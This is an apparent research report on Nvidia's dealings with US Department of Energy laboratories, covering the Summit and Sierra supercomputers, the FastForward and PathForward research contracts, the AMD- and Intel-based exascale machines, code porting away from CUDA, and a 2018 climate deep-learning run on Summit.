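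The Department of Energy named Nvidia's Volta GPU in its announcement about two and a half years before Nvidia introduced the first Volta chip, the V100, so the laboratories were committing to a chip that was still only planned. Such a customer needs regular access to the supplier's engineers and unpublished designs, and has a strong interest in the supplier's success. This is probably the best argument that the relationship was closer than a sale. But Nvidia was going to sell the V100 to other customers too, and the risk of a delay fell first on IBM.

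Both machines used far fewer, larger nodes than Titan. Summit had 4,608, each with two IBM Power9 processors and six V100s. Sierra had 4,320, each with two Power9s and four V100s. IBM had built six links of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, into each Power9. In Summit, three GPUs shared each processor's links, so each GPU could exchange data with the processor at 50 GB per second in each direction. In Sierra, only two GPUs shared them, which gave each 75 GB per second. Titan's GPUs could exchange data at no more than 8 GB per second. Programs still ran fastest when they kept their data on the GPU, but moving it took much less time than before.

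| | Titan | Summit | Sierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Livermore |
| First on the TOP500 | November 2012 | June 2018 | June 2018 |
| Prime contractor | Cray | IBM | IBM |
| Nvidia GPUs | 18,688 K20X | 27,648 V100 | 17,280 V100 |
| Best Linpack score, petaflops | 17.59 | 148.60 | 94.64 |
| Peak, petaflops | 27.1 | 200.79 | 125.71 |
| Power, megawatts | 8.2 | 10.1 | 7.4 |
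| Linpack petaflops per megawatt | 2.1 | 14.7 | 12.7 |

Livermore had expected two systems of about 150 petaflops each, with Sierra arriving in 2017. Summit's peak speed was considerably higher than that, and Sierra's was somewhat lower. Summit entered the TOP500 in first place, while Sierra entered in third and moved up to second in November 2018. Summit was more than eight times as fast as Titan on Linpack and used 23% more power.

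At the announced price, Nvidia could have earned at most $325 million from the two machines. They had 44,928 GPUs between them, so Nvidia would have received about $7,200 per GPU if IBM had passed on all of it. Nvidia must have received much less, because the $325 million also paid for 17,856 Power9 processors, the memory, the network and the rest of the hardware. IBM and Nvidia did not publish the price of the chips.

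### How much of Summit's speed came from Nvidia

A supercomputer's peak speed is the number of operations it would do if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. To find the GPUs' share for Summit, start with the Power9 processors, whose contribution is easy to calculate:

1. Summit had 4,608 nodes with two processors each, and each processor had 22 cores. That makes 202,752 cores.
2. Each core could do eight double-precision operations per cycle, at 3.07 billion cycles per second. That is 24.56 billion operations per second.
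3. All the cores together could therefore do 202,752 × 24.56 billion, or about 4.98 petaflops.
4. The whole machine's peak was 200.79 petaflops, which leaves 195.81 for the GPUs.
5. Their share was 195.81 / 200.79, or 97.5%.

This comes to 7.08 trillion operations per second for each V100. Nvidia advertised 7.8 trillion, at a higher clock rate. Using that number raises the share slightly, to 97.7%. The same calculation gives about 90% for Titan.

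The GPUs also supplied most of Summit's memory bandwidth, which can matter more than peak speed because many simulations spend most of their time waiting for data. Each V100 could read its memory at 900 GB per second and each Power9 at about 170, so the GPUs had roughly 94% of the total. A program that didn't use the GPUs had access to only a small fraction of Summit's speed and bandwidth.

The V100 was also the first Nvidia chip with *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply small tables of 16-bit numbers and add up the results in higher precision. Using them, each V100 could do up to 125 trillion operations per second, or 3.5 exaflops across all of Summit. Oak Ridge therefore advertised Summit as capable of more than three exaflops for AI, four years before any machine on the TOP500 reached one exaflop on Linpack. In double precision, Summit's peak was 0.2 exaflops.

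### What the two machines did, and when they stopped

Summit was open to outside researchers, who used it for work ranging from simulating materials and fusion plasmas to training neural networks. Sierra served NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which simulates nuclear weapons. Livermore also bought Lassen, a smaller version of Sierra for unclassified research.

Oak Ridge shut Summit down in November 2024. Sierra was still 23rd on the TOP500 in November 2025. Neither is on the June 2026 list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), although Summit's score would have ranked 19th. Laboratories retire machines like these because old hardware gets expensive to power and repair, and because they need the space and electricity for its replacement.

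### Perlmutter, Polaris, Venado and others

The laboratories kept buying Nvidia's chips after Summit and Sierra, mostly for medium-sized machines.

| System | Laboratory | Year | Prime contractor | Nvidia chips | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lassen | Livermore | 2018 | IBM | 3,168 V100 | No longer on the TOP500 |
| Perlmutter | Berkeley | 2021 | HPE | 7,168 A100 | 34th, 79.23 petaflops |
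| Polaris | Argonne | 2021 | HPE | 2,240 A100 | Below 39th |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2024 | HPE | 2,560 GH200 and 920 Grace CPU superchips | 26th, 98.51 petaflops |
| Kestrel, GPU part | National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly National Renewable Energy Laboratory) | 2024 | HPE | At least 512 H100 | 118th, 18.40 petaflops |
| Hops | Sandia | 2024 | Dell | 256 H100 | 186th, 10.03 petaflops |

Some of these counts are derived from core totals in the TOP500, which counts each of a GPU's main blocks of arithmetic units as one core, so an A100 has 108 and an H100 has 132. A GPU node in Kestrel has two 64-core processors and four H100s, or 656 cores. TOP500 (2026) lists 83,968 cores for Kestrel's GPU part, which equals exactly 128 nodes, or 512 GPUs. The actual number could be higher, because a laboratory can leave nodes out of the Linpack run. Los Alamos evidently did so with Venado, whose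 core count corresponds to only 2,360 of its 2,560 GH200s.

Perlmutter went to Berkeley Lab's computing centre, NERSC, which serves researchers across the Office of Science. It started with 1,536 GPU nodes, each with four A100s and one AMD processor, according to the laboratory's *Perlmutter Debuts in the Top 5 of the Top500*. Its core count later rose by the equivalent of another 256 nodes. The centre's director, Sudip Dosanjh, called Linpack, the Top500 benchmark, "a useful stress test", but the laboratory said it had designed the machine for its users' workload, not the ranking.

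Argonne bought Polaris when its planned exascale machine, Aurora, was running late. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and AMD-Powered Polaris Supercomputer* attributes the delay to production problems with Intel's server processors. Argonne used Polaris's Nvidia hardware partly to prepare for Aurora. Aurora was to have Intel GPUs, which can't run CUDA programs directly, and *Polaris*, from Argonne's computing centre (ALCF), says users can test OpenMP and SYCL, two ways of writing programs that work on several companies' chips.

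Nvidia supplied more of Venado than it had of Titan or Summit. Venado's GH200 chips combine a GPU with Grace, Nvidia's general-purpose processor, and the two can exchange data at 450 GB per second in each direction. HPE manufactured the machine, but Los Alamos, HPE and Nvidia "combined on the design and installation", according to insideHPC's *Los Alamos Announces Nvidia-HPE AI Supercomputer ‘Venado’* (2024). That could mean that the three designed it jointly, or only that Nvidia helped fit its newest product into a customer's machine.

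Nvidia, which bought the network company Mellanox in 2020, supplied both the GPUs and the network for Sandia's Hops. Livermore added a small Dell cluster in 2025 that ranked 433rd in June 2026 and, judging by its core count, has 80 H100s. By this time Nvidia was also selling complete supercomputers under its own name, including to Japan's SoftBank, but it didn't manufacture any of the laboratory systems in the table.

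These purchases support Nvidia's claim to have worked with the laboratories continuously, but they also show that it became less prominent in DOE's computing. In November 2021 Summit, Sierra and Perlmutter were second, third and fifth on the TOP500. By June 2026 the highest-ranked laboratory machine with Nvidia chips was Venado, at 26th. Only 27 new systems joined the list in November 2026 and none reached the top ten (TOP500, 2026), so Venado's position can't have changed much. DOE's three fastest machines, in second, third and fourth place, have GPUs from AMD and Intel.

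## Paid research contracts, and the exascale machines built without Nvidia chips

In the years before its first exascale machine, DOE paid Nvidia for research meant to make such computers possible. The payments began in 2012 and the last project ended in 2021. The relationship therefore went beyond sales, but DOE also paid Nvidia's main rivals through the same programmes and then chose the rivals' chips, so the payments don't show that Nvidia was a favoured partner.

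### Paying for research instead of a machine

Laboratories mostly receive reports from a research contract. According to the Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Statement of Considerations* for FastForward, the first of these programmes, the companies would write up their technical work, results and lessons learned, and DOE expected no hardware or software. DOE hoped the companies would turn the research into products. Some years later, the laboratories could buy those products or a rival's.

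William Harrod, who directed computing research at the Office of Science, gave the reason for the contracts in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Department of Energy Awards $62 Million in Contracts* (2012). Companies design chips for the wider market, which might not share DOE's needs for calculation, data movement and reliability. DOE didn't want to fund anything a company already planned to sell soon. It looked for ideas that could reach the market in five to ten years and would also sell outside the laboratories.

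By default, the government owns what a large company invents under such a contract. DOE gave up that right if the company paid at least 40% of the total cost. The government kept a free licence for its own use and "march-in rights", which let it intervene if the company did not put an invention to use. The company could also keep its technical data from the public for up to five years, which suited Nvidia well because its competitors had to wait to read about the results.

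### Twenty picojoules

The programmes aimed for an exaflop on 20 megawatts. Dividing the power by the speed gives the energy that the whole machine may use for each operation:

20 × 10^6 watts / 10^18 operations per second = 20 × 10^-12 joules, or 20 picojoules.

Titan used about 466 picojoules per operation on Linpack, and Summit, six years later, still used 68. Better arithmetic circuits alone would not have been enough, because fetching a number from off-chip memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. The companies therefore worked on memory, connections between chips and networks as well as processors.

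| Programme | Announced | DOE's total | Nvidia's award | Nvidia's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward | 2012 | $62.5 million | $12.4 million | Low-power processor design |
| DesignForward | 2013 | $25.4 million | $8.5 million | Networks for GPUs |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | $99.2 million | Unpublished | Design of a whole node |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | $10 million | None | None |
| PathForward | 2017 | $258 million | Unpublished | Efficient GPUs, resilience to faults |

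The FastForward contract is the best documented. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Fast Forward* puts Nvidia's award at $12,398,893, almost the same as AMD's $12.6 million and well below Intel's $19 million. If Nvidia paid the minimum share, it added about $8.3 million. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, wrote in insideHPC's *Nvidia Wins $12 Million FastForward R&D Contract* (2012) that the two-year contract covered processors, circuits, memory, fast signalling and programming. He proposed a chip with thousands of simple, efficient cores for most of the work and a few fast cores for steps that must run in sequence. Scientists at seven laboratories were to check that the design suited their programs.

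DesignForward paid for the design of networks to connect the processors in exascale supercomputers. Berkeley Lab's *$25.4 Million for Exascale Supercomputer Interconnect Design* (2013) describes Nvidia's part as network designs for "massively threaded processors", meaning GPUs. A trade report, CDRinfo's *U.S. Government Awards NVIDIA $8.5M for Exascale Research* (2013), puts Nvidia's award at $8.5 million, which would be about a third of the $25.4 million total. Nvidia was building on work it had begun under FastForward.

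Nvidia's share of FastForward 2 is harder to determine. insideHPC (2014) gives AMD's award as $32 million, which left about $67 million for Nvidia, IBM, Intel and Cray. NVIDIA's *Government Projects* describes the work as a continuation of FastForward, focused on energy efficiency, ease of programming and resilience. Resilience matters more as machines grow. If each of 50,000 GPUs fails once in ten years on average, the machine loses one about every 1.8 hours, and a week-long calculation has to continue through many failures.

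PathForward was the largest programme. The Department of Energy (2017) promised AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel and Nvidia $258 million over three years, and the companies' own contributions were to bring the total to at least $430 million. DOE's share eventually grew to more than $280 million over four years, according to Kothe (2025), former director of DOE's Exascale Computing Project, which ran PathForward. If the 2017 sum had been split evenly, Nvidia would have received $43 million. Adding an even share of the FastForward 2 funding that did not go to AMD would bring Nvidia's total to around $80 million, but only $20.9 million of that has a published basis.

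Dally called PathForward "our sixth DOE research and development contract" in the Exascale Computing Project's *PathForward Vendors Weigh In on Funding Announcement*. The programmes in the table account for only four. He may have been counting two DARPA contracts, which would also explain why CDRinfo called DesignForward Nvidia's fourth.

FastForward paid Nvidia about $6.2 million a year, or half a percent of the roughly $1.15 billion the company spent on research and development in its 2013 financial year. The money was probably too little to change the company's direction, but it could support a research group working on problems that the product teams would otherwise have left for later. Matthew Bolitho, a director of architecture at Nvidia, described PathForward similarly in the Exascale Computing Project's *"Forward" Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial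 Intelligence*, saying it gave the company "a mandate to do work now" on technologies it had been considering for the future.

### What came out of the research

All six PathForward companies finished their work, and by October 2021 they had met all 267 milestones, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Non-Proprietary Companion to the Q1 CY2021 PathForward Final Assessment*. The count is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because each company negotiated its own milestones, which differed greatly in size. The project kept the detailed assessments confidential to protect the companies' secrets.

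Each contract had a working group with members from six laboratories. The laboratories gave the companies *proxy apps*, short programs that imitate the demanding parts of a real simulation but leave out its secrets and most of its hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A company could run a proxy app on a simulated chip, see where it ran slowly, and change the design before making the chip. Simon Steely of Intel recalled "hackathons" at which laboratory staff ran their own workloads on Intel's simulators. If Nvidia's working group worked similarly, PathForward came close to joint development, although Nvidia kept the patents.

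The Exascale Computing Project does not name any Nvidia product that came out of the programmes, but it credits them with parts of products from three rivals: AMD's MI300A, which puts a processor and a GPU in one package; Cray's Slingshot network; and Intel's DAOS storage system.

Faster links between chips are the most likely candidate. FastForward covered fast signalling, and Nvidia later sold NVLink, which Summit used, and NVSwitch, a chip that lets many GPUs exchange data at full speed. But Nvidia announced NVLink in March 2014, less than two years after FastForward began, so it had probably started work on NVLink before the program. NVSwitch came out in 2018, which fits the dates better. In *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation*, a talk to the National Science Board, Dally (2025) put NVSwitch and tensor cores next to Summit on a timeline but didn't attribute either to a DOE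 contract. The only item he marked as DOE-funded was the 2001 Stanford research that led to Brook.

### Engineering money attached to a purchase

DOE also pays for development when it orders a machine. Buyers call this *non-recurring engineering*, design work that the supplier does once, however many copies it later sells. Bronis de Supinski of Livermore, PathForward's main technical lead, said this money goes into a machine that a laboratory has ordered, while the ideas PathForward funds "may or may not come to fruition" in one.

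The purchase of Summit and Sierra included such engineering work, and the Department of Energy (DOE) planned to include it for its exascale machines too, according to the department's *Statement of Considerations* for those purchases. The companies again had to pay 40% if they wanted the patents. Neither DOE nor IBM, the prime contractor, published how much of the engineering money went to Nvidia. Adapting NVLink to IBM's Power9 processor is the kind of task that money would have covered.

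The Department of Energy (DOE) also funded engineering work for Perlmutter, Berkeley's machine with Nvidia A100s. According to its *Statement of Considerations* for that purchase, DOE planned to build on FastForward, DesignForward and the work for Summit and Sierra, and to require open-source release of any original software it paid for. A company could still sell software it had adapted from its own existing products. That exception could matter a lot for Nvidia, since most of its software builds on CUDA.

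### Three exascale machines

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Livermore |
| GPUs | AMD | Intel | AMD |
| Prime contractor | Cray, later HPE | Intel | Cray, later HPE |
| Contract announced | May 2019 | March 2019 | August 2019 |
| Value | Over $600 million | Over $500 million | $600 million |
| First exaflop on the TOP500 | June 2022 | June 2024 | November 2024 |
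| Linpack score in November 2025, exaflops | 1.353 | 1.012 | 1.809 |
| Megawatts per exaflop on Linpack | 18 | 38 | 16 |
| Rank in June 2026 | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |

Companies' bids are confidential, so there is no public comparison of AMD's offer with whatever Nvidia offered. Efficiency may be one reason Oak Ridge chose AMD. Frontier did about 52 billion operations per joule when it entered the TOP500, or 19 megawatts per exaflop, just inside the target. (The Exascale Computing Project gives 14.5, presumably because it uses a higher speed.) Perlmutter, built at about the same time with Nvidia's best chip, the A100, did about 27 billion operations per joule. AMD had designed its MI250X largely for double precision, and its peak was 47.9 trillion such operations per second, compared with 9.7 trillion for the A100, or 19.5 trillion with the A100's tensor cores.

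Nvidia caught up quickly. In November 2022 a small machine at the Flatiron Institute in New York reached 65 billion operations per joule with Nvidia's next chip, the H100, but Oak Ridge had needed its GPUs in 2021.

Livermore took longer to choose the processors for El Capitan. Its contract with Cray left them unspecified, and in March 2020 the lab chose AMD's and raised the expected speed from 1.5 exaflops to 2. AMD eventually supplied the MI300A, in which the processor and the GPU share the same memory. Programs on Summit had to copy data between the two, but on El Capitan both can work on the same data without copying it.

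Argonne ordered the original Aurora from Intel in 2015, in the same joint purchase as Summit and Sierra. It was to reach 180 petaflops in 2018, but Intel cancelled the chip. DOE and Intel replaced the order with an exascale machine due in 2021, which further trouble with Intel's chips delayed until 2023. Because Argonne was renegotiating an existing contract with Intel, its 2019 decision wasn't simply a choice of Intel over Nvidia.

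### Why DOE wants several suppliers

Aurora's delays are a good argument for having several suppliers. If all three machines had needed Intel's GPU, DOE would have had no exascale machine in 2022. DOE had planned for this risk by asking for different designs at Oak Ridge and Argonne, its two main centres for open science.

Competition also affects the price, because a laboratory that can run its programs on only one company's chips has little bargaining power. PathForward was partly meant to give DOE credible alternatives, and the Exascale Computing Project says the research made several bids more competitive, even though some of the six companies' technology was not used in any of the three machines. Nvidia's research may have helped DOE get a better deal from AMD. No one outside the bidding can check this, but the possibility is a sensible reason for DOE to fund research by a company whose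 chips it may not buy.

Another consideration is influence over chip design. AI companies now buy far more GPUs than laboratories do, and they want low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's B300, an AI chip from 2025, does about 1.2 trillion double-precision operations per second, roughly a sixth as many as each V100 in Summit did. Nvidia sells other chips with much higher double-precision performance, but a buyer with no alternative would have to hope that Nvidia kept selling them. In its *Statement of Considerations* (2024) for New Frontiers, DOE warned that companies' plans "threaten to have a hugely disruptive and costly impact" on its scientific programs. New Frontiers is a new series of research contracts, on the same 40% terms, that Oak Ridge planned to run until 2030.

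### How the laboratories moved their software

Having several suppliers makes more work for programmers, because code written for one company's chips often has to be adapted for another's. Every large GPU machine that DOE bought between 2012 and 2018 used Nvidia's chips, so by 2019 the laboratories had years of CUDA code to move. They had two main ways to do this.

AMD's HIP is the more direct, because it copies CUDA's structure and most of its vocabulary. For example, the CUDA command `cudaMalloc`, which reserves GPU memory, becomes `hipMalloc`. A translation tool makes most of these changes automatically. HIP programs also run on Nvidia's GPUs, where HIP passes the commands on to CUDA with little loss of speed, so scientists could convert and test their programs on Summit before Frontier existed.

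Getting good performance takes longer. Nvidia's GPUs run threads (parallel copies of a small program) in groups of 32, and AMD's MI250X uses groups of 64. A program written for groups of 32 may run slowly or give wrong answers on the AMD chip. Programs that call Nvidia's math libraries also need AMD's equivalents, which may lack a function or run it more slowly.

Kokkos, a C++ library that Sandia began, avoids committing to either company. Suppose a program has to move a million particles:

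1. The scientist writes the rule for moving one particle, and asks Kokkos to apply it to all of them.
2. Kokkos turns this into CUDA for an Nvidia GPU, HIP for AMD's or SYCL for Intel's. For an ordinary processor, it spreads the particles over the cores.
3. Kokkos also arranges the data to suit the chip. A processor core handles one particle at a time, so it helps to store that particle's *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates together. On a GPU, 32 threads read the *x* of 32 particles at the same moment, so it is faster to store all the *x* values next to one another.

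The third step saves a lot of work, because changing the layout by hand can mean editing every line that uses the data. But scientists first have to rewrite their programs around Kokkos, and the programs may run somewhat slower than code that an expert has tuned for one chip. Livermore has a similar library called RAJA.

DOE spent $1.8 billion over seven years on the Exascale Computing Project, in which more than 2,000 people adapted 25 applications and over 70 software packages to the new machines. That sum covered much more than moving code away from CUDA, since some programs had never used a GPU. Still, the size of the effort suggests why a university group with a few programmers might stay with Nvidia. Even QUDA, the quark physics library, now also runs on AMD's GPUs.

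### Lux and Discovery

In October 2025 DOE announced two more AMD machines for Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, as part of a $1 billion public-private partnership. Lux is an AI system with AMD's MI355X GPUs, and AMD, HPE and Oracle planned to have it running in early 2026. Discovery will succeed Frontier and use a later AMD GPU, the MI430X, for both simulation and AI. HPE is to deliver it in 2028, and Oak Ridge expects to open it to users in 2029.

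Oak Ridge prepared for Discovery as it had for earlier machines. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2024) issued bidders a draft engineering contract with separate columns for the seller's and the laboratory's shares of each milestone's price. AMD's relationship with Oak Ridge is now much like Nvidia's in the years of Titan and Summit, and AMD made its own science pledge in 2026.

### How far the work "continued"

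Nvidia's place in the laboratories changed. A slide from the Exascale Computing Project (2024) lists the laboratories' large machines from 2012 onwards. It notes "Only NVIDIA GPUs" for the earlier years and GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia for the later ones.

The laboratories nevertheless kept working with Nvidia. DOE was still paying the company under PathForward in 2019 and 2020, when the laboratories chose AMD and Intel for their exascale machines, and Summit and Sierra were in full use. In July 2021, while Argonne waited for Aurora, its computing centre published a training talk on Nvidia's latest GPU, *Inside the NVIDIA Ampere A100 GPU in ThetaGPU and Perlmutter* (ALCF, 2021). ThetaGPU extended an Argonne supercomputer with 24 computers that Nvidia had built itself. More machines with Nvidia chips followed, including Polaris in 2021 and Venado in 2024.

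Nvidia therefore kept working with the national laboratories as a group, but not with every laboratory or on every kind of work. Oak Ridge has not chosen Nvidia for a flagship machine since Summit, and Livermore has not since Sierra. The paid research has the clearest end, since PathForward's last milestones were in 2021. Any claim of unbroken collaboration after that depends on sales and on the software that Nvidia and the laboratories wrote together.

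## Joint development of scientific and quantum software

Nvidia and the laboratories have written software together, besides buying and selling chips. The best-documented case is a 2018 climate study with six authors from Nvidia and six from Berkeley Lab and Oak Ridge. The quantum computing work Nvidia has announced since October 2025 is weaker evidence of joint development, because an important part of it is still only planned and most of the speedups were reported by the organisations doing the work.

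A project counts as joint development here if Nvidia and a national laboratory both assigned staff to it, both contributed code, or co-authored the paper reporting it. Staff involvement alone is weak evidence, since any supplier may send engineers to help a customer use its products. Code is better evidence because open-source projects record who wrote each change.

### Preparing programs for Titan, Summit and Sierra

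Around 2010, Oak Ridge set up the Center for Accelerated Application Readiness because few scientists had programs that could use Titan's GPUs. It chose six programs and gave each a team of the program's developers, laboratory staff, and engineers from Cray and Nvidia.

A team first measured where the program spent its time, then reorganised those parts so that a GPU could do thousands of calculations independently, and finally wrote the GPU version. It also had to check the new results against the old ones. This takes some judgement because the two versions rarely match exactly, since adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding.

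Oak Ridge estimated that each program took one to three person-years and reorganising the code took 70 to 80% of that time. Most of the effort was therefore not specific to Nvidia's chips, and much of it would have carried over to AMD's.

| Program | What it simulates | Speed of a Titan node, compared with two Opterons |
|---|---|---|
| S3D | Burning fuel | 2.2 times |
| Denovo | Neutrons in a nuclear reactor | 3.8 times |
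| LAMMPS | Moving atoms and molecules | 7.4 times |

Oak Ridge made these early measurements itself, comparing a Titan node, which had one Opteron and one K20X, with a Cray node that had two Opterons and no GPU. The baseline is fair because the laboratory could have bought such nodes instead. In theory, the Titan node could do (0.14 + 1.31) / (2 × 0.14), or about 5.2, times as many double-precision operations per second. The speedup for S3D was less than half of that. The speedup for LAMMPS was more than 5.2 because it did some of its arithmetic in lower precision.

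The reported speedup depends heavily on the baseline. The two Opterons had 32 cores in total, so if Oak Ridge had compared S3D's performance with its performance on a single core, it could have reported a speedup of about 70 for the same program.

Nvidia's contribution is harder to isolate. Its engineers worked on the teams, but the main paper on S3D's conversion, published in 2012, had one author from Cray, two from DOE laboratories and none from Nvidia.

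Oak Ridge chose 13 more programs for Summit in 2015. By then the purchase of Summit and Sierra included a *centre of excellence* at each laboratory, where engineers from IBM and Nvidia worked with the scientists. Livermore needed some of these engineers to hold security clearances because many of its programs are classified. The centres meet the test of shared staff, but they were partly a service to the customer because they were included in the purchase.

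The laboratories made similar arrangements with other companies. Berkeley's readiness programme, NESAP, began with the Intel chips in its Cori supercomputer. *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) describes how NESAP later used a small group of Cori nodes with eight V100s each to adapt and test programs. Oak Ridge repeated its programme with AMD and Cray before Frontier arrived. Such help is therefore normal for a large purchase, whoever makes the chips.

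### OpenACC and the hackathons

Most scientists had no team of engineers, and many found it too much work to rewrite a program in CUDA. OpenACC was meant for these scientists. Nvidia, Cray and two makers of compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for a chip) published its first version in November 2011, while Oak Ridge was preparing for Titan.

With OpenACC, a scientist leaves the program mostly as it is and adds hints for the compiler. For example, if a loop updates the temperature in a million cells, the scientist writes `#pragma acc parallel loop` on the line above it to mark the updates as independent of one another. The compiler then produces a GPU version of the loop. A compiler that doesn't support OpenACC ignores the hint, so the same program still runs on an ordinary processor.

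As with CUDA, the difficult part is to avoid repeatedly copying data between the CPU and GPU. Scientists add further hints that keep the data on the GPU from one loop to the next, and finding the right places for them takes practice.

Oak Ridge held its first OpenACC hackathon in October 2014. Teams brought their own programs and spent about a week working on them with mentors from laboratories, universities and companies, including Nvidia. Other centres copied the format, and the organisation behind OpenACC now runs hackathons around the world with Nvidia's support.

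OpenACC can reasonably be considered joint work. Companies started it, but Oak Ridge joined the organisation that writes the standard and paid Mentor Graphics to add support for it to the free compiler GCC. Nvidia had the most influence, particularly after it bought PGI, one of the two compiler makers, in 2013. AMD and Intel put more effort into OpenMP, a similar but older standard.

### The 2018 climate study

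In *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics*, Kurth, Luehr and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to find tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in the output of a climate model. The model represents the Earth's surface as a grid of 1,152 × 768 points and records 16 quantities at each one, such as temperature, wind and water vapour. The network classified each point as part of a tropical cyclone, part of an atmospheric river, or neither.

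Climate scientists want an outline of each storm so they can measure the rain and wind inside it. Previously, they mostly reported summary numbers, such as how many storms a simulation produced worldwide.

The team had about 63,000 of these maps and used 80% of them for training. The storms had been marked by existing software using fixed rules, not by hand. To find an atmospheric river, the software calculated how much water vapour the wind was carrying, kept the top 5% of points, and looked for long, narrow regions at middle latitudes. The network therefore learned to imitate these rules. Kurth and colleagues thought some of its outlines looked better than the software's, but scoring the network against the same rules can't show whether they were.

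Storms were also rare. About 98.2% of the points were background, belonging to neither kind of storm, so a network could be 98.2% accurate without ever finding a storm, and one did learn to do this. The team therefore gave more weight to mistakes on rare classes. Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency would have made a cyclone point count over 1,000 times as much as a background point, and differences that large made training with 16-bit numbers unstable. The team used the inverse square root instead, which penalized missing a cyclone point about 37 times as heavily as a false alarm.

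The main network was a modified version of DeepLabv3+, a design for ordinary photographs. Its first half shrinks the map to 144 × 96 points to recognise large patterns, and its second half enlarges it again to draw the outlines. The standard version stops at a quarter of the original resolution to save computation, but the team rebuilt it to restore the full resolution because storms have irregular edges. The modified network had 66 layers and 43.7 million adjustable numbers, and training it on one map took 14.41 trillion arithmetic operations.

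#### Training on 27,360 GPUs

The team used 4,560 of Summit's nodes, with six GPUs each. One step of the training went as follows:

1. Each GPU had its own copy of the network and ran it on two maps.
2. It compared the results with the labels and calculated how to change each of the 43.7 million numbers to reduce the error.
3. All 27,360 GPUs averaged these changes.
4. Every GPU applied the same average, so the copies stayed identical.

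The team first had to get the maps to the GPUs fast enough. On the whole machine, training the smaller of the two networks tested would have required 5.23 terabytes of data a second, more than twice what Summit's shared file system could deliver. The team therefore copied 1,500 maps to each node's local storage before training began. In the first attempt, with 1,024 nodes, an average of 23 nodes read each file separately, and the copying took 10 to 20 minutes and made the file system almost unusable for everyone else. The team then had one node read each file and send copies to the others over the network, which got 4,500 nodes ready within seven minutes.

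The other problem was averaging the changes. The team used Horovod, a free library from Uber, which relied on a single process to put the averaging operations in the same order on every GPU. With more than a hundred such operations in each step, that process would have had to handle millions of messages a second. The team reduced the load to thousands by arranging the processes in a tree, so that each one exchanged messages only with its neighbours. For the averaging itself, the team used Nvidia's NCCL library to combine results from the six GPUs within each node, and MPI, the usual system for sending messages in a supercomputer, to combine results from different nodes.

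Other people could use this work afterwards. In *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics*, a talk at Nvidia's conference, Kurth, Romero and colleagues (2019) reported that Nvidia and Amazon had integrated the split averaging into Horovod, and that NCCL had gained its own tree-based methods. They also said that the project had given Berkeley insights for designing Perlmutter. The network became DeepCAM, a standard test of how fast supercomputers can train AI. Because the study had shared staff, code and authorship, it is hard to describe as anything but joint development. It shared a 2018 Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award in supercomputing, with a genetics study led by Oak Ridge.

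#### What 1.13 exaflops means

To calculate the speed, the team multiplied the number of operations in the network by the number of maps processed per second. The best rate was 1.13 exaflops, and the sustained rate, a median over time, was 0.999. OLCF's *Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge, NVIDIA Team Breaks Exaop Barrier* (2018) called the project the first "exascale-class" deep learning application. This was a different milestone from exascale on the TOP500, which no machine reached until Frontier in 2022.

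| Measurement on Summit | Size of the numbers | Petaflops | Share of the maximum for that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack, best score | 64 bits | 148.6 | 74% |
| Climate network, sustained | 32 bits | 325.8 | 76% |
| Climate network, sustained | 16 bits | 999.0 | 29% |
| Climate network, best rate | 16 bits | 1,130 | 33% |

The highest speed in the table is 7.6 times the Linpack score, but it is for 16-bit operations, and Summit could do about 17 times as many of those per second as the 64-bit operations used in Linpack. A 16-bit answer would also fail Linpack's accuracy check. The 32-bit run used about the same share of the hardware's maximum as Linpack did. The 16-bit runs used a much smaller share, partly because the arithmetic was so fast that moving data took up more of the time.

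A later test, HPL-AI, allows a fairer comparison. It solves the same kind of equations as Linpack, but does most of the calculation in low precision and then corrects the answer to double precision, much as the quark physics library QUDA does. Summit scored 445 petaflops on HPL-AI in 2019, about three times its Linpack score.

The gap between 16-bit peak performance and Linpack scores has since widened. *AERIS* (2025), which describes a weather model that Argonne trained on Aurora, gives the peak speed of each of Aurora's Intel GPUs as 458 trillion 16-bit operations a second. All 63,744 GPUs together could therefore do about 29 exaflops at that precision, compared with Aurora's Linpack score of 1.012 exaflops.

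#### What the network learned

The record run tested Summit's speed more than the network's ability to learn. It processed 54,720 maps in a single step, more than the roughly 50,000 in the training set. The team used at most 1,024 nodes for the runs that continued until the network had learned the task.

They scored the network by dividing the area that both it and the labels marked as storm by the area that either marked. The best result was 73%. *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics* (Kurth, Treichler and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides for DOE's scientific advisers, adds that the score fell to about 55% when a step included more than 1,500 maps. If the network and the labels each mark 100 points, a score of 73% means they have about 84 points in common, and 55% means about 71. Using more GPUs made training faster but, at least with the settings the team had then, made the network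 less accurate.

The laboratories could do this kind of work with other companies, and could get very high speeds from Nvidia's chips by themselves. Berkeley had tackled a related task a year earlier on about 9,600 nodes with Intel chips, in *Deep Learning at 15PF* (2017). That project sustained 13.27 petaflops, according to *Deploying Scientific AI Networks at Petaflop Scale* (2020). In *Exascale Deep Learning to Accelerate Cancer Research* (2019), researchers from Oak Ridge and Stony Brook University reached 1.301 exaflops on Summit in half precision (16 bits) without a co-author from Nvidia. But their work came later, when the methods and software were more mature.

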